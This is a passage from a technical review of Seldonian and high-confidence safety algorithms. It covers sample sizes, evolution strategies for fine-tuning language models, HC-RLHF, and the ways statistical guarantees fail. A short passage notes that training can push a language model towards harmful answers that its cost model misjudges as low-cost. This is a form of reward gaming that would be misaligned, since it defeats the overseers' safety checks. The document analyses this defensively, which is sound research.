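min(new probability of a, β × old probability of a)

where β limits how much more often the blend can take an action than the old policy did, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the choice is between a standard dose that causes harm on 4% of days and a larger dose that causes harm on 10%. The old policy uses the larger dose on 20% of days and the new one on 60%.

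| β | Share of days on the larger dose | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% (the old policy) | 5.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 60% (the new policy) | 7.6% |

A user who tolerates a harm rate of α = 6% would want β = 1. The true harm rates are unknown, so the method estimates the risk for each β by applying importance weights to past records. To be cautious, it adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss. It starts with the smallest β, raises it step by step, and stops at the last value before the estimated risk first exceeds α.

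The method needs the probabilities that both policies assign to each action, but not the new policy's training program or loss function. It can produce the blend by drawing actions from one of the policies and randomly rejecting some, so it can regulate a finished model without retraining it. After each round, the method adds the regulated policy's results to the records for the next round.

The guarantee concerns the average risk over possible sets of records:

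average risk ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one record is replaced. With α = 0.06, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the average risk is at most about 7.9%.

A Seldonian guarantee controls how often a policy's risk exceeds a limit, not the average risk. Suppose half of all possible data sets led to a policy with a 2% risk and the other half to one with a 10% risk. The average risk would be 6%, meeting a target of α = 6%, but a Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and δ = 0.05 could return the 10% policy on at most 5% of data sets. The Seldonian algorithm could, however, return policies with a 6% risk on 95% of data sets and a 100% risk on the rest, for an average of 10.7%, so neither guarantee implies the other. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, who developed Conformal Policy Control, cite the Seldonian work as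 an example of stronger guarantees that need more assumptions or more cautious bounds.

Their theorem requires exact weights, which take too much computation over many rounds, so the experiments used approximations. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on protein design, and an infeasible sequence counted as a violation. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control kept the share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. Such a loose limit may be acceptable when a violation wastes a test, but not when it injures a patient.

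## How much data and computation does it take, and does it reach large models?

The number of records a safety test needs depends on how far the candidate model is from the limit and on the size of the smallest group, but not on the number of parameters. The same test can therefore check a linear formula or a language model.

The search is harder to scale. Standard CMA-ES becomes impractical well below a million parameters, and a Seldonian method for language models published in 2025 trains them with gradients instead. Simpler evolution strategies can now fine-tune models with billions of parameters, but the studies described below do not combine them with a safety test.

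### How many records the test needs

Suppose the candidate's average in the safety data is better than the limit by a distance h. With Hoeffding's inequality, the candidate passes if the number of records m satisfies

m ≥ b² ln(1/δ) / (2h²)

where b is again the range of the values. For the hospital's dosing rule, b = 2, h = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, which gives 4 × 3.00/(2 × 0.0009), or about 6,660 patients. The matching formula for Student's t is m ≥ (σt/h)², and with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 it gives about 270.

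| | Hoeffding | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.03, δ = 0.05 | 6,660 | 270 |
| Half the distance, h = 0.015 | 26,600 | 1,080 |
| A tenth of the distance, h = 0.003 | 666,000 | 27,100 |
| Stricter confidence, δ = 0.01 | 10,200 | 540 |

Halving a candidate's distance from the limit quadruples the data needed, while cutting δ to a fifth at most doubles it here. Raising the confidence level therefore takes less extra data than accepting a candidate closer to the limit. The most accurate acceptable models are often the closest to the limit, so they often need the most data.

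At these sample sizes, a candidate whose true distance from the limit is 0.03 would have only about a 50% chance of passing. To raise that chance to 95%, the hospital would need about 1,080 patients with the t bound and 9,600 with Hoeffding's.

### Small groups and intersections

When a constraint compares two groups, the smaller group determines how much data the test needs. The 2017 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues pairs records from the two groups, so it has only as many pairs as the smaller group has records, and it ignores the larger group's remaining records.

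Suppose a lender's limit on the approval gap is 0.15 and the candidate's gap is 0.09. With δ = 0.05, split between the two ends of the interval, the test needs about 530 pairs with the t bound and about 2,050 with Hoeffding's. The total number of safety records depends on how common the smaller group is.

| Smaller group's share of applicants | Student's t | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,050 | 4,100 |
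| 10% | 5,300 | 20,500 |
| 1% | 53,000 | 205,000 |

The last row could describe an intersection, such as women over 60 from one ethnic minority. If the lender calculates each group's rate from all of that group's records instead of pairing records, the t figures for the two smaller groups fall by nearly half, because the larger group's rate then has almost no sampling error. But some definitions of fairness need more data, such as equal opportunity, which counts only people who would repay. If 40% of the smaller group would repay, the lender needs two and a half times as many records from that group.

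Testing many groups at once makes the problem worse, mainly because the groups become small. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* defines up to 5.7 billion protected subgroups for US census data. That is far more than the number of people in the United States, so most of the subgroups are empty. Dividing δ = 0.05 among that many tests would multiply Hoeffding's sample size by only about 8.5, since δ appears inside a logarithm.

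### Half a million applicants or 1,500

Thomas and colleagues compared the two bounds in the 2017 version of their hiring simulation, using 2,000 simulated data sets of each size. To return a model more than half the time, the algorithm needed about 500,000 applicants with Hoeffding's inequality but only about 1,500 with the t bound.

The difference is so large because the sample-size formulas square the range and the standard deviation. A range of about 26 standard deviations would be enough to explain a ratio of 500,000 to 1,500.

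The same calculation suggests why the experiment on Brazilian students used the t bound. Grades ran from 0 to 4, so a prediction could be wrong by up to 4 points in either direction, and the difference between two students' errors has a range of 16. With a limit of 0.05, even a model with no gap would need about 189,000 pairs to pass under Hoeffding's inequality. If the two groups were equal in size and 80% of the records went to the safety test, that would take about 472,000 students, but the data set had only 43,303.

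### Bounds between the two extremes

A user does not have to choose between a very cautious bound and an approximate one. The empirical Bernstein inequality is valid for any independent values within a known range, like Hoeffding's, but it also uses the standard deviation measured in the data:

U = Z̄ + σ √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1))

The hospital's rule would pass this test with about 1,690 patients, a quarter of the number Hoeffding's bound requires. The last term is not zero even when the standard deviation is 0, so the tumour network that passed the t test by luck would have failed this test.

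When each record is either a failure or a success, the exact binomial test from the sixth section needs even fewer records. For the tumour network's limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 malignant tumours with no misses, while Hoeffding's formula, with b = 1 and h = 0.001, would require about 1.5 million.

### Dividing the data

The search cannot use data reserved for the safety test, and published algorithms reserve very different shares. Thomas and colleagues reserved 80% of the data in their regression experiments, RobinHood 60%, Weber and colleagues 40%, and Luo and colleagues 10%.

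The differences largely follow model size. A linear model with nine weights can learn most of what it needs from a fifth of 43,303 students, so the rest is more useful for narrowing the margin. A neural network may need nearly all the data for training. Reducing the safety share from 80% to 10% makes the margin 2.8 times as wide, which matters a lot with 1,000 records and much less with 100,000. The user must choose the split before seeing any safety test results.

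### The cost of evaluating candidates

The search usually takes much more computation than the test. Thomas and colleagues identified the search as the main bottleneck in their regression algorithms, even though they used gradient descent, and left open whether anyone could make it much faster.

A black-box search has to score every model it tries. In *EvoGrad* (2025), Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues compared optimisers on COCO, a standard collection of mathematical test functions. They counted a problem as solved when the result came within 1% of the best known value, on a scale they adjusted for each problem.

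| Optimiser | Problems solved | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 61% | 72,000 |
| Powell | 63% | 69,000 |
| BFGS | 50% | 90,000 |
| Nelder–Mead | 44% | 103,000 |
| EvoGrad² | 95% | 45,000 |

The first four are among the five optimisers that the Seldonian Toolkit offers for its barrier route. Powell, the toolkit's default, did about as well as CMA-ES. The last is Kfir and colleagues' own method, which trains a neural network to estimate gradients from the scores. The test functions are not fairness problems with a barrier, so the ranking might be different for those problems, but the number of evaluations gives an idea of how much computation they would take.

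If scoring one model takes a millisecond, as it might for a small linear model, 72,000 evaluations take 72 seconds. If each evaluation requires ten seconds of retraining, they take more than eight days. With an hour of training per model, they would take over eight years.

Running evaluations in parallel helps only up to a point, because CMA-ES can train all the models in one generation at the same time but needs their results before starting the next. With ten settings to search, a default generation has ten models, so ten machines would still need 300 days for the hour-long training runs. When each evaluation requires retraining a model, a method designed for few trials, such as FairBO, is a better fit.

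### CMA-ES and its covariance matrix

The default number of trial models grows slowly with the number of parameters d, from 24 for a thousand parameters to 45 for a million. The covariance matrix C grows much faster because it has d rows and d columns, as Nomura and colleagues describe.

| Parameters | Entries in C | Memory in double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes |
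| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8 exabytes |

The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough, but the memory required still grows in proportion to d². The algorithm also needs the matrix's square root to draw trial models, and the standard ways of calculating it take time proportional to d³.

Even when the covariance matrix C fits in memory, CMA-ES needs many generations to learn it. In Hansen's default settings, the learning rate for the evolution path's contribution to C is roughly 2/d² when the number of parameters, d, is large. With 1,000 parameters, that part of the update would need about half a million generations to replace most of the old matrix.

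Two kinds of variants save memory by restricting C. Separable CMA-ES, which Nomura and colleagues include in their library, keeps only the diagonal, so a million parameters need 8 megabytes. It can learn that one weight tolerates larger changes than another, but not that two weights should change together. This is a serious limitation if, for example, raising the weight on income keeps the approval gap constant only when the weight on debts also changes. Low-rank variants add a few learned directions to a simple matrix. With ten directions and a million parameters, they store about ten million extra numbers, instead of the trillion in a full matrix, and can represent the ten most important combinations of weights.

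Another solution is to search fewer parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies that used CMA-ES to adjust only a small part of a language model. One study adjusted the 325 parameters of a last layer, and another adjusted up to 1,600 parameters of an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights. A later method, ESSA, first trains adapters by gradient, then splits them into directions, which stay fixed, and strengths, which CMA-ES adjusts. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports that ESSA did about as well as a standard reinforcement-learning method on mathematical reasoning, in much less time.

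### A safety test for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) kept the Seldonian safety test but replaced the black-box search with gradient training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

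Their method, HC-RLHF, uses one set of comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and another to train a cost model for harmfulness. The constraint is

g(θ) = (average cost of the model's answers) − τ

where the user chooses the threshold τ. Training maximises the reward while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin below τ. This margin is deliberately wide: four times the t margin for a training batch plus twice the t margin for the safety data. The safety test then applies the t bound to the costs of answers to held-out prompts. (The printed algorithm and proof leave τ out of the values they test, which is correct only when τ is 0.)

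The researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, they trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. No run returned a model that broke the constraint, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% that δ allows. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the failure rate would have been the same without it, and the experiment is better evidence for the cautious training than for the test.

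Another experiment, with 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test, compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, a similar method without the wide margin or the test. Both produced acceptable models at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did so at −9 and −12. Each method had only one run per threshold. GPT-4 also compared how Llama 3.2-3B models trained with the two methods answered 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with the rest tied. It found HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

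The test itself needed little data. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the t margin is about 2% of the standard deviation of the cost. This margin doesn't depend on the model's size, so a larger model takes longer to answer each prompt but doesn't need more prompts.

### Evolution strategies with billions of parameters

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using an evolution strategy much simpler than CMA-ES. Each step has four parts.

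1. Make 30 copies of the current model θ and add random noise to every weight: θᵢ = θ + σεᵢ.
2. Score each copy's answers to get a reward Rᵢ.
3. Turn the rewards into z-scores: Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).
4. Move the model towards the better copies: θ ← θ + (α/30) Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

The random noise has a fixed variance that is the same in every direction, so the program has no covariance matrix to store. It stores the random seed instead of the noise and regenerates the noise when needed. It also avoids the memory that gradient training uses for backpropagation.

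The method works with scores that change in steps, such as the share of correct answers, because the average score over the cloud changes smoothly as the cloud moves. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy for a score that depends on both a model's answer and its statement about whether it knows the answer. Such a score is difficult to handle with ordinary gradient training. A fairness constraint that compares a model's answers about two groups raises a similar difficulty.

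### Why 30 copies can be enough

In theory, so few samples should give a poor direction. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, divided each step into a useful part, along the gradient of the reward, and a random part at right angles to it. If the reward is approximately linear near the current model, their average sizes are

useful part = α

random part = α √((d − 1)/N)

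where N is the number of copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part is about 15,000 times as large as the useful part. Keeping the ratio constant would require N to grow in proportion to d, which is the usual reason for expecting gradient-free search to fail in high dimensions.

The random parts of different steps point in unrelated directions and partly cancel out, while the useful parts can add up. If the gradient kept the same direction for 500 steps, the ratio would fall from 15,000 to about 680. The random movement would still be much larger than the useful movement, but it does little harm if the reward hardly changes in most directions.

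Dailey and colleagues found that the model can improve even when every randomly changed copy is worse than the original. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a task where the model must write a calculation that reaches a target number. Partway through training, almost none of the 30 copies beat the current model, yet its score kept rising. With so many parameters, all the random changes have almost the same length and tend to reduce the reward by similar amounts, but the small differences in reward still show which directions are better. Following only the best of the 30 copies also improved the model, but less than averaging all of them.

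Researchers disagree about how many copies are necessary. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that searching all the weights directly is ineffective and unstable for language models, and that the search should use fewer dimensions. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. Larger models were less sensitive to the number of copies. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute part of the problem to the z-scores. With two copies, the z-scores are +1 and −1 whether the copies differ by one correct answer or by a hundred. Without this normalisation, two copies were enough to improve capable models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on two tasks.

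Sarkar and colleagues took the opposite approach and reduced the computation and memory that large populations need. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the simplest version stores about 8,000 random numbers per copy of the model instead of 16.8 million. Training with large populations became about a hundred times faster, and in one experiment they trained a small language model from scratch using 1,048,576 copies. The simpler noise reduces accuracy, but *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates that it increases the sampling variance by only about 0.1% for a matrix of this size.

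### Do evolution strategies match reinforcement learning?

Qiu and colleagues reported that their method beat reinforcement learning on Countdown for all seven models they tried. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategy and got different results. The table shows the percentage of Countdown problems that two of the models solved after training. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Qiu and colleagues reported results for two versions of it, and the table gives the better one.

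| Model | Study | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |

GRPO did far better in the second study, so much of the original advantage may have come from a weak version of GRPO. GRPO was ahead in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks and two models. Abdi and colleagues describe the differences as 3 to 4 percentage points, which fits most of their results but not the 22-point difference for Llama on Countdown.

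They also found that as the evolution strategy trained Qwen on Countdown, the model's accuracy on an unrelated common-sense test fell by about 10%, and it kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO, as one would expect if most of each step is random. This matters for safety because a model that was acceptable before training could change in ways that the reward does not measure.

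Qiu and colleagues' own evidence on side effects is more favourable to the evolution strategy. When they rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. The evolution strategy did not do this in any of four runs at each of two settings, and its answers stayed closer to the original model's.

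### Adding a constraint to these methods

The evolution-strategy studies above aim for a higher reward, and none of them adds a statistical constraint with a user-chosen δ. The Seldonian proof would still hold if an evolution strategy produced the candidate and a safety test on held-out prompts decided whether to return it. The test would add little computation. Dailey and colleagues' training runs used 12 million answers (500 steps × 30 copies × 800 problems), compared with 4,000 for a safety test like the one in HC-RLHF.

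The search would need more care, because the barrier function does not work well with z-scores. Suppose 29 of 30 copies are likely to pass the safety test and have rewards between 0 and 1, while the other fails and scores about −100,000. The failing copy then has a z-score of −5.4, and the others all have z-scores of about 0.19. The step moves away from the failing copy, but the differences in reward among the rest have almost no effect on it. CMA-ES avoids this by using ranks. An evolution strategy could do the same, or it could use a multiplier for the constraint, as HC-RLHF does.

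### Gradient training has no complete guarantee either

When gradients are available, training a large network with them is usually much faster than black-box search, but the theory of gradient-based training under fairness constraints is also incomplete. The 2025 benchmark of fairness-constrained training found no algorithm that is proven to converge to a suitable solution for the general problem. Such a convergence guarantee is different from a limit on the probability of returning an unfair model.

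The problem is difficult because the algorithm must estimate both the loss and the constraints from small batches of data, and because a neural network can give both of them sharp bends and many local optima. No existing proof covers all of these difficulties. Of the methods in the review that can estimate constraints from batches, only three also allow "at most" limits. One of the three requires linear constraints. Fairness constraints on a neural network are not linear, but the benchmark includes the method anyway for lack of a better alternative.

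The experiments were also far from the scale of a language model. They ran on a laptop, and the network had two hidden layers with 64 and 32 units. The paper reports 194 parameters in total, which must be a mistake, since the connections between those two layers alone need 2,048. The constraints limited differences between groups in average loss rather than in approval rates, because differences in approval rates change in steps.

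In one experiment that compared people of five marital statuses, training with a penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. A proof of convergence would not have ruled this out, because an algorithm can find the best solution for its training data and still exceed the limit on new people.

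## When does the guarantee fail or mislead?

A Seldonian algorithm limits the probability that it returns an unacceptable model, taken over all the data sets it might have received. Runs that return No Solution Found (NSF) count as successes, so this guarantee is weaker than many users will assume. The guarantee also depends on a valid bound, on data that represent the people the model will be used on, and on a constraint that captures the harm the user cares about.

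### What the 5% refers to

Suppose an algorithm with δ = 0.05 runs on 1,000 independent data sets and returns NSF 940 times. Of the 60 models it returns, 40 are unacceptable. It fails on 4% of the data sets, so the guarantee holds, but two-thirds of the models it returns are unacceptable.

This can happen when the search is poor and there is little safety data. If 800 of the 1,000 candidates are unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 40 will pass. If the data are so limited that only 10% of the 200 acceptable candidates pass, they add only 20, so about two-thirds of the candidates that pass are unacceptable.

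In general, the share of returned models that are unacceptable is at most δ divided by the solution rate.

| Solution rate | Highest possible share of unacceptable models among those returned, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 6% | 83% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

This matters to an inspector who reviews only the new models in use, because 40 of those 60 models are unacceptable. It matters less to a patient who would keep an acceptable old treatment after NSF, because the run has at most a 5% chance of making that patient's treatment worse.

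A paper's wording can hide this difference. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a Seldonian algorithm as certifying, with high probability, the solution it returns, which is correct only if NSF counts as a solution. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that NSF is safe, but every candidate passed in their 30 runs, so the two ways of counting gave the same result.

The problem shrinks as the data grow. Weber and colleagues adapted RobinHood's proof to their own algorithm, and the adapted proof implies that almost all the models returned are acceptable when there is enough data. In their main experiment, the algorithm returned a model in 91% of runs with 4,096 records, so with δ = 0.1, at most 11% of those models could be expected to break a given constraint.

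A user could report the solution rate alongside δ. One data set gives only one result, but the user can estimate the rate by running the whole algorithm on many data sets resampled from the candidate data. A user who expects a low rate can also choose a smaller δ in advance. Publishing the upper bound for every candidate, including those that fail, would also help, because the 95% confidence level applies to all the bounds together, not just those of passing models.

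The guarantee doesn't limit the size of a violation, but a model with a large violation is much less likely to pass the test than one with a small violation. In the earlier loan example, with 500 people in each group and a limit of 0.15, a model with a true gap just above 0.15 has about a 2.5% chance of passing. A model with a true gap of 0.20 has about a 0.02% chance.

### Several constraints at once

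Each constraint has its own δ, but a user who wants several constraints to hold together doesn't have to divide δ among them. As with Learn then Test, if an algorithm returns a model only when it passes every test, the probability that it returns a model violating at least one constraint is no greater than the largest δ.

Adding constraints makes the algorithm return "No Solution Found" (NSF) more often. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests has only a 35% chance of passing all of them.

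### When Student's t is too optimistic

As the tumour example showed, Student's t can fail when harms are rare, because a sample without any harms has no spread, so the bound adds no margin. Collecting more data doesn't always help. Suppose a hospital scores a severe reaction as 100 and any other outcome as 0, and requires the average to be at most 0.4. A new dosing rule causes a severe reaction in 1 of every 200 patients, so its true average is 0.5 and the hospital should reject it. With δ = 0.05, the rule passes if the safety data contain few enough reactions by chance.

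| Patients in the safety data | Reactions with which the rule passes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 37% |
| 500 | 0 | 8% |
| 750 | 0 or 1 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 4% |

The failure rate doesn't fall steadily as the data grow, because at some point the rule can pass with one reaction instead of none.

An exact binomial test would need at least 748 patients to pass any rule, and Hoeffding's inequality would need about 94,000, even if none of them had a reaction. Importance sampling can cause the same problem as rare harms, because a few records may have very large weights.

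The measured failure rates are reassuring but not conclusive. Weber and colleagues saw no unacceptable model in 500 runs, which suggests a failure rate below 0.6%. But their outcome was a yes/no prediction plus normally distributed noise, which suits a t bound. Most searches also propose acceptable candidates, which cannot cause a failure even if the bound is poor. A harder test would evaluate a candidate slightly over the limit thousands of times on data with rare harms.

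Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state their false assumptions clearly and to ensure that the failure rate stays close to δ on most problems. If even the t bound needs too much data, they suggest a weaker standard that lets an algorithm return a model unless someone could use the same data to show with high confidence that the model is unfair. They do not find this guarantee satisfying, but they also reject a shortage of data as a reason to ignore the constraint.

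### When the population changes

A safety test applies to the population that supplied the safety data. Suppose a loan model approves 60% of both men and women in cities, but 55% of men and 30% of women in rural areas. If 20% of applicants of each sex are rural, the overall gap between men and women is 5 points. If the rural share rises to 60%, the gap grows to 15 points, even though the approval rates within cities and rural areas are the same as before.

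*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of change demographic shift. Its method, Shifty, covers cases where the user knows the new proportions or can give a range for them. Shifty assumes that only the proportions change, so rural applicants, for example, must have the same mix of features, outcomes and sexes as before.

When the proportions are known, Shifty weights each safety record by its group's new share divided by its old share. In the example, a rural record counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and a city record 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. Shifty then calculates the usual t bound from the weighted records. With these weights, the data are about as informative as half as many unweighted records.

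If the user gives only a range of proportions, Shifty uses the highest bound for any proportions in that range. With a rural share between 20% and 60%, the worst case in the example is 60%, so the model would fail a limit of 10 points. Shifty finds the worst case by numerical search. Unlike the search for a candidate, this search affects the guarantee, because the bound may be too low if the search misses the worst proportions. The risk should be small with few groups.

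Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult income data and the records of Brazilian students, with δ = 0.05 and 25 training sets of each size. On Adult, the constraints compared Black and white people while the ratio of men to women changed. In the version with known proportions, one sex fell from 32% to 15% of the population. On the student data, the constraints compared women and men while the racial mix changed. One racial group fell from 87% to 60% and another rose from 0.6% to 30%.

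Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5% after the population shift in every experiment. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the Adult constraints on the original population but often broke them after the shift. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn, a method designed for a different kind of population change, often failed both before and after, with exceptions such as Fairlearn with equal opportunity on Adult. Some failures were small. RFLearn always broke the 5-point demographic parity limit on Adult, but by an average of only 1.75 points after the shift.

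Shifty was about as accurate as the ordinary Seldonian algorithms on Adult and needed slightly more data. On the student data, it usually returned NSF for three of the five fairness definitions, whose limits were strict. The other methods had failure rates above 5% in those cases.

The experiments created each shift by resampling, so Shifty's assumptions held exactly. With 25 runs, even zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 11%. The student group's share rose from 0.6% to 30%, which gave each student a weight of about 50. A few people could therefore strongly influence the result, and a t bound is least reliable in such cases. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if the groups themselves change or their proportions leave the stated range. They recommend exact bounds for very small data sets.

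A model can also cause a shift in the data. Thomas and colleagues cite research on services that repeatedly retrain their models. People a service treats badly may leave it, so their group makes up less of the next training set and the bias may grow.

Chittepu and colleagues describe Seldonian algorithms as robust because they need no knowledge of the data's distribution, but the guarantee still assumes that the distribution doesn't change. If users send a language model more hostile prompts than those in the safety data, the harm from its answers may exceed the bound.

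### Corrupted records

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied what happens when someone adds false records to the safety data. In the worst case, a single false record could seriously violate the guarantees of several existing methods. They did not need to consider false records in the candidate data, because these can lead to worse candidates but do not weaken the safety test.

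These methods are sensitive to false records because importance sampling can give one record a very large weight. But in the loan test, each of the 1,000 pairs of applicants counts equally and has a value between −1 and 1, so one false pair can change the average by at most 0.002.

False records can come from accidents as well as from attackers. One system for treating sepsis learned from doctors' handwritten notes, which could realistically contain a wrong drug or patient name. Ozisik and Thomas argue that an algorithm that withstands the worst possible records will also withstand accidental errors.

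Their defence, Panacea, caps the weight of each record. The user states how many records might be corrupt and how much error is tolerable, and the algorithm calculates the cap. Panacea was much more robust than the existing methods in experiments that included a diabetes simulation. But records with large weights can also be genuine, so the cap may remove real evidence in favour of a good policy and make NSF more likely.

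In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), one referee doubted that users could always give a realistic limit on the number of corrupt records. Another asked how much worse the worst case is than ordinary errors. The meta-review suggested telling readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's own safety requirements. A diabetes treatment, for example, would still need medical oversight.

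### Rules that do harm later

A model can satisfy a fairness definition on the day of the decision and still leave a disadvantaged group worse off. Suppose a repaid loan raises the borrower's savings by $1,000 and a default lowers them by $3,000. A lender approves 40 people from group B, of whom 34 repay, so the group gains a net $16,000. To match group A's approval rate, the lender approves another 20, of whom only 10 repay. These extra loans cost the group a net $20,000, so it ends up $4,000 worse off than with no loans.

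Weber and colleagues' algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), constrains such delayed effects directly:

g(θ) = τ − (the group's average later outcome under the new model)

The outcome might be savings two years after the decision, and τ might be the group's average under the current model. The bank needs records of past decisions and their outcomes, but not a formula for how loans affect savings. ELF reweights these records by importance sampling, as in the dosing example.

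ELF assumes that a given decision has the same effect on a given person whichever model makes it. This assumption could fail if a new model approved so many mortgages that house prices rose. As with the dosing records, the old model must also have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. Weber and colleagues point out that many classifiers already assign some probability to every answer, but that meets the requirement only if the bank drew its decisions at random from those probabilities.

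Finally, the guarantee assumes that the world doesn't change between collecting the data and using the model. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is especially doubtful for delayed effects, because the bank has to wait years to observe them. They leave changing conditions to future work.

One test of ELF used records of young people in US foster care. The task was to predict from five facts about work and education whether a person would have a full-time job after leaving care. The constraints required that the average delayed impact be no worse than under the old model, for Black and for white people separately, with δ = 0.1 for each.

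ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint. The other methods were ordinary logistic regression and three fairness methods that enforced standard definitions such as demographic parity. All four always broke the constraint for Black people, and each broke the other constraint often or always.

The delayed impact was synthetic, however. In the main experiment, it was 0.9 times the prediction plus random noise, so a positive prediction always helped. Each constraint therefore in effect required the new model to give the group positive predictions at least as often as the old model did. ELF satisfied the constraints without knowing the formula, which is useful evidence that the method works. But the other methods were enforcing different rules, so their failures are not surprising. The experiment does not show that demographic parity would harm real people in foster care.

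With 1,000 records, ELF was 83% accurate, while the other methods exceeded 90%. The gap narrowed with more data. When predictions had less influence on the outcome, ELF returned NSF more often because their effect was harder to distinguish from the noise.

Weber and colleagues also describe how to combine delayed constraints with ordinary fairness definitions but did not test the combination. They note that someone could use the same method to enforce bias, since the algorithm accepts whatever constraint the user writes.

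### Errors in the measurements

A safety test can check only what the data record. Suppose a model's true approval gap is 0.18 and the limit is 0.15. If 10% of the people recorded in each group really belong to the other, and the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, the measured gap shrinks to

(1 − 0.1 − 0.1) × 0.18 = 0.144

With enough data, the model will almost always pass. More records make this problem worse because they narrow the margin around the wrong value. A user who knows that the two error rates total at most 0.2 can compensate by lowering the limit on the measured gap from 0.15 to 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12.

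Errors in the recorded outcomes are harder to correct. Data on reoffending often record new arrests, not new offences. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, a model with equal error rates for arrests may have unequal error rates for offences. Giguere and colleagues cite a method for handling biased labels, but its assumptions conflict with Shifty's, so a user cannot simply combine the two.

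Chittepu and colleagues' language-model constraint has a similar weakness because it depends on the scores from their cost model. Training pushes the language model towards answers with low scores, which may include harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as low-cost. The safety test uses the same scores, so it would not detect those answers. The researchers' small comparison judged by GPT-4 is a partial check, because GPT-4 did not use the cost model's scores.

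### Behaviour nobody specified

Thomas and colleagues do not claim to address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered, or to give machines human values. They already stated both limits in the 2017 preprint. They aim to help people who know what they want to prevent but have no effective way to make a learning algorithm prevent it.

Even a user who knows the risks has to make difficult choices. For diabetes treatment, Thomas and colleagues leave practitioners to decide whether a slight increase in mild low blood sugar is acceptable in return for a large reduction in high blood sugar, and which numbers count as "slight", "mild" and "large".

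Once someone notices a new kind of harm, the user can add a constraint and rerun the algorithm, preferably with new safety data, but the model may already have affected people by then.
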